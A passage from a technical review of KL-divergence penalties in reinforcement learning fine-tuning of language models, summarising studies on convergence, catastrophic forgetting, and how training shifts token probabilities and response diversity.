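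They also prove that policy-gradient training without a penalty converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that each update fits the policy almost completely to its own correct answers. Ordinary training takes small steps and can end at a different policy. In the earlier example with two correct answers, it ended 0.19 nats above the minimum. Reinforcement learning may stay closer to the reference model than SFT does, but it does not necessarily reach the closest accurate policy.

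Experiments give mixed results on whether restoring the KL penalty protects earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty failed to prevent forgetting across a sequence of visual reasoning tasks and made new tasks harder to learn. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports only a modest effect. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty improved faster on visual mathematics at first but later deteriorated, and it did worse on general benchmarks than the penalised model. The four studies used different models and tasks, so the benefit probably depends on how far training would move the model without the penalty and how closely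 the training prompts relate to the abilities at risk.

A KL path also needs a second measurement to show how the model changed. *GRPO-λ* (2025) plots KL during mathematics training and finds that its new method has higher accuracy and higher KL than GRPO, which leaves open whether it is more efficient or has only moved further from the reference model. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) instead tracked the variety of responses and found that their wording, logic and meaning all became steadily more uniform under both GRPO and DAPO.

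*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three reasoning models with their base models on a mathematics contest, using 32 responses per question. The distribution of KL over tokens was nearly the same whether the base model or the trained model had written the text, but the signed log-ratio clearly separated the two. The tokens whose probability rose most included "wait", "combine" and "simplify", which suggests that much of the change was in how the models reason.
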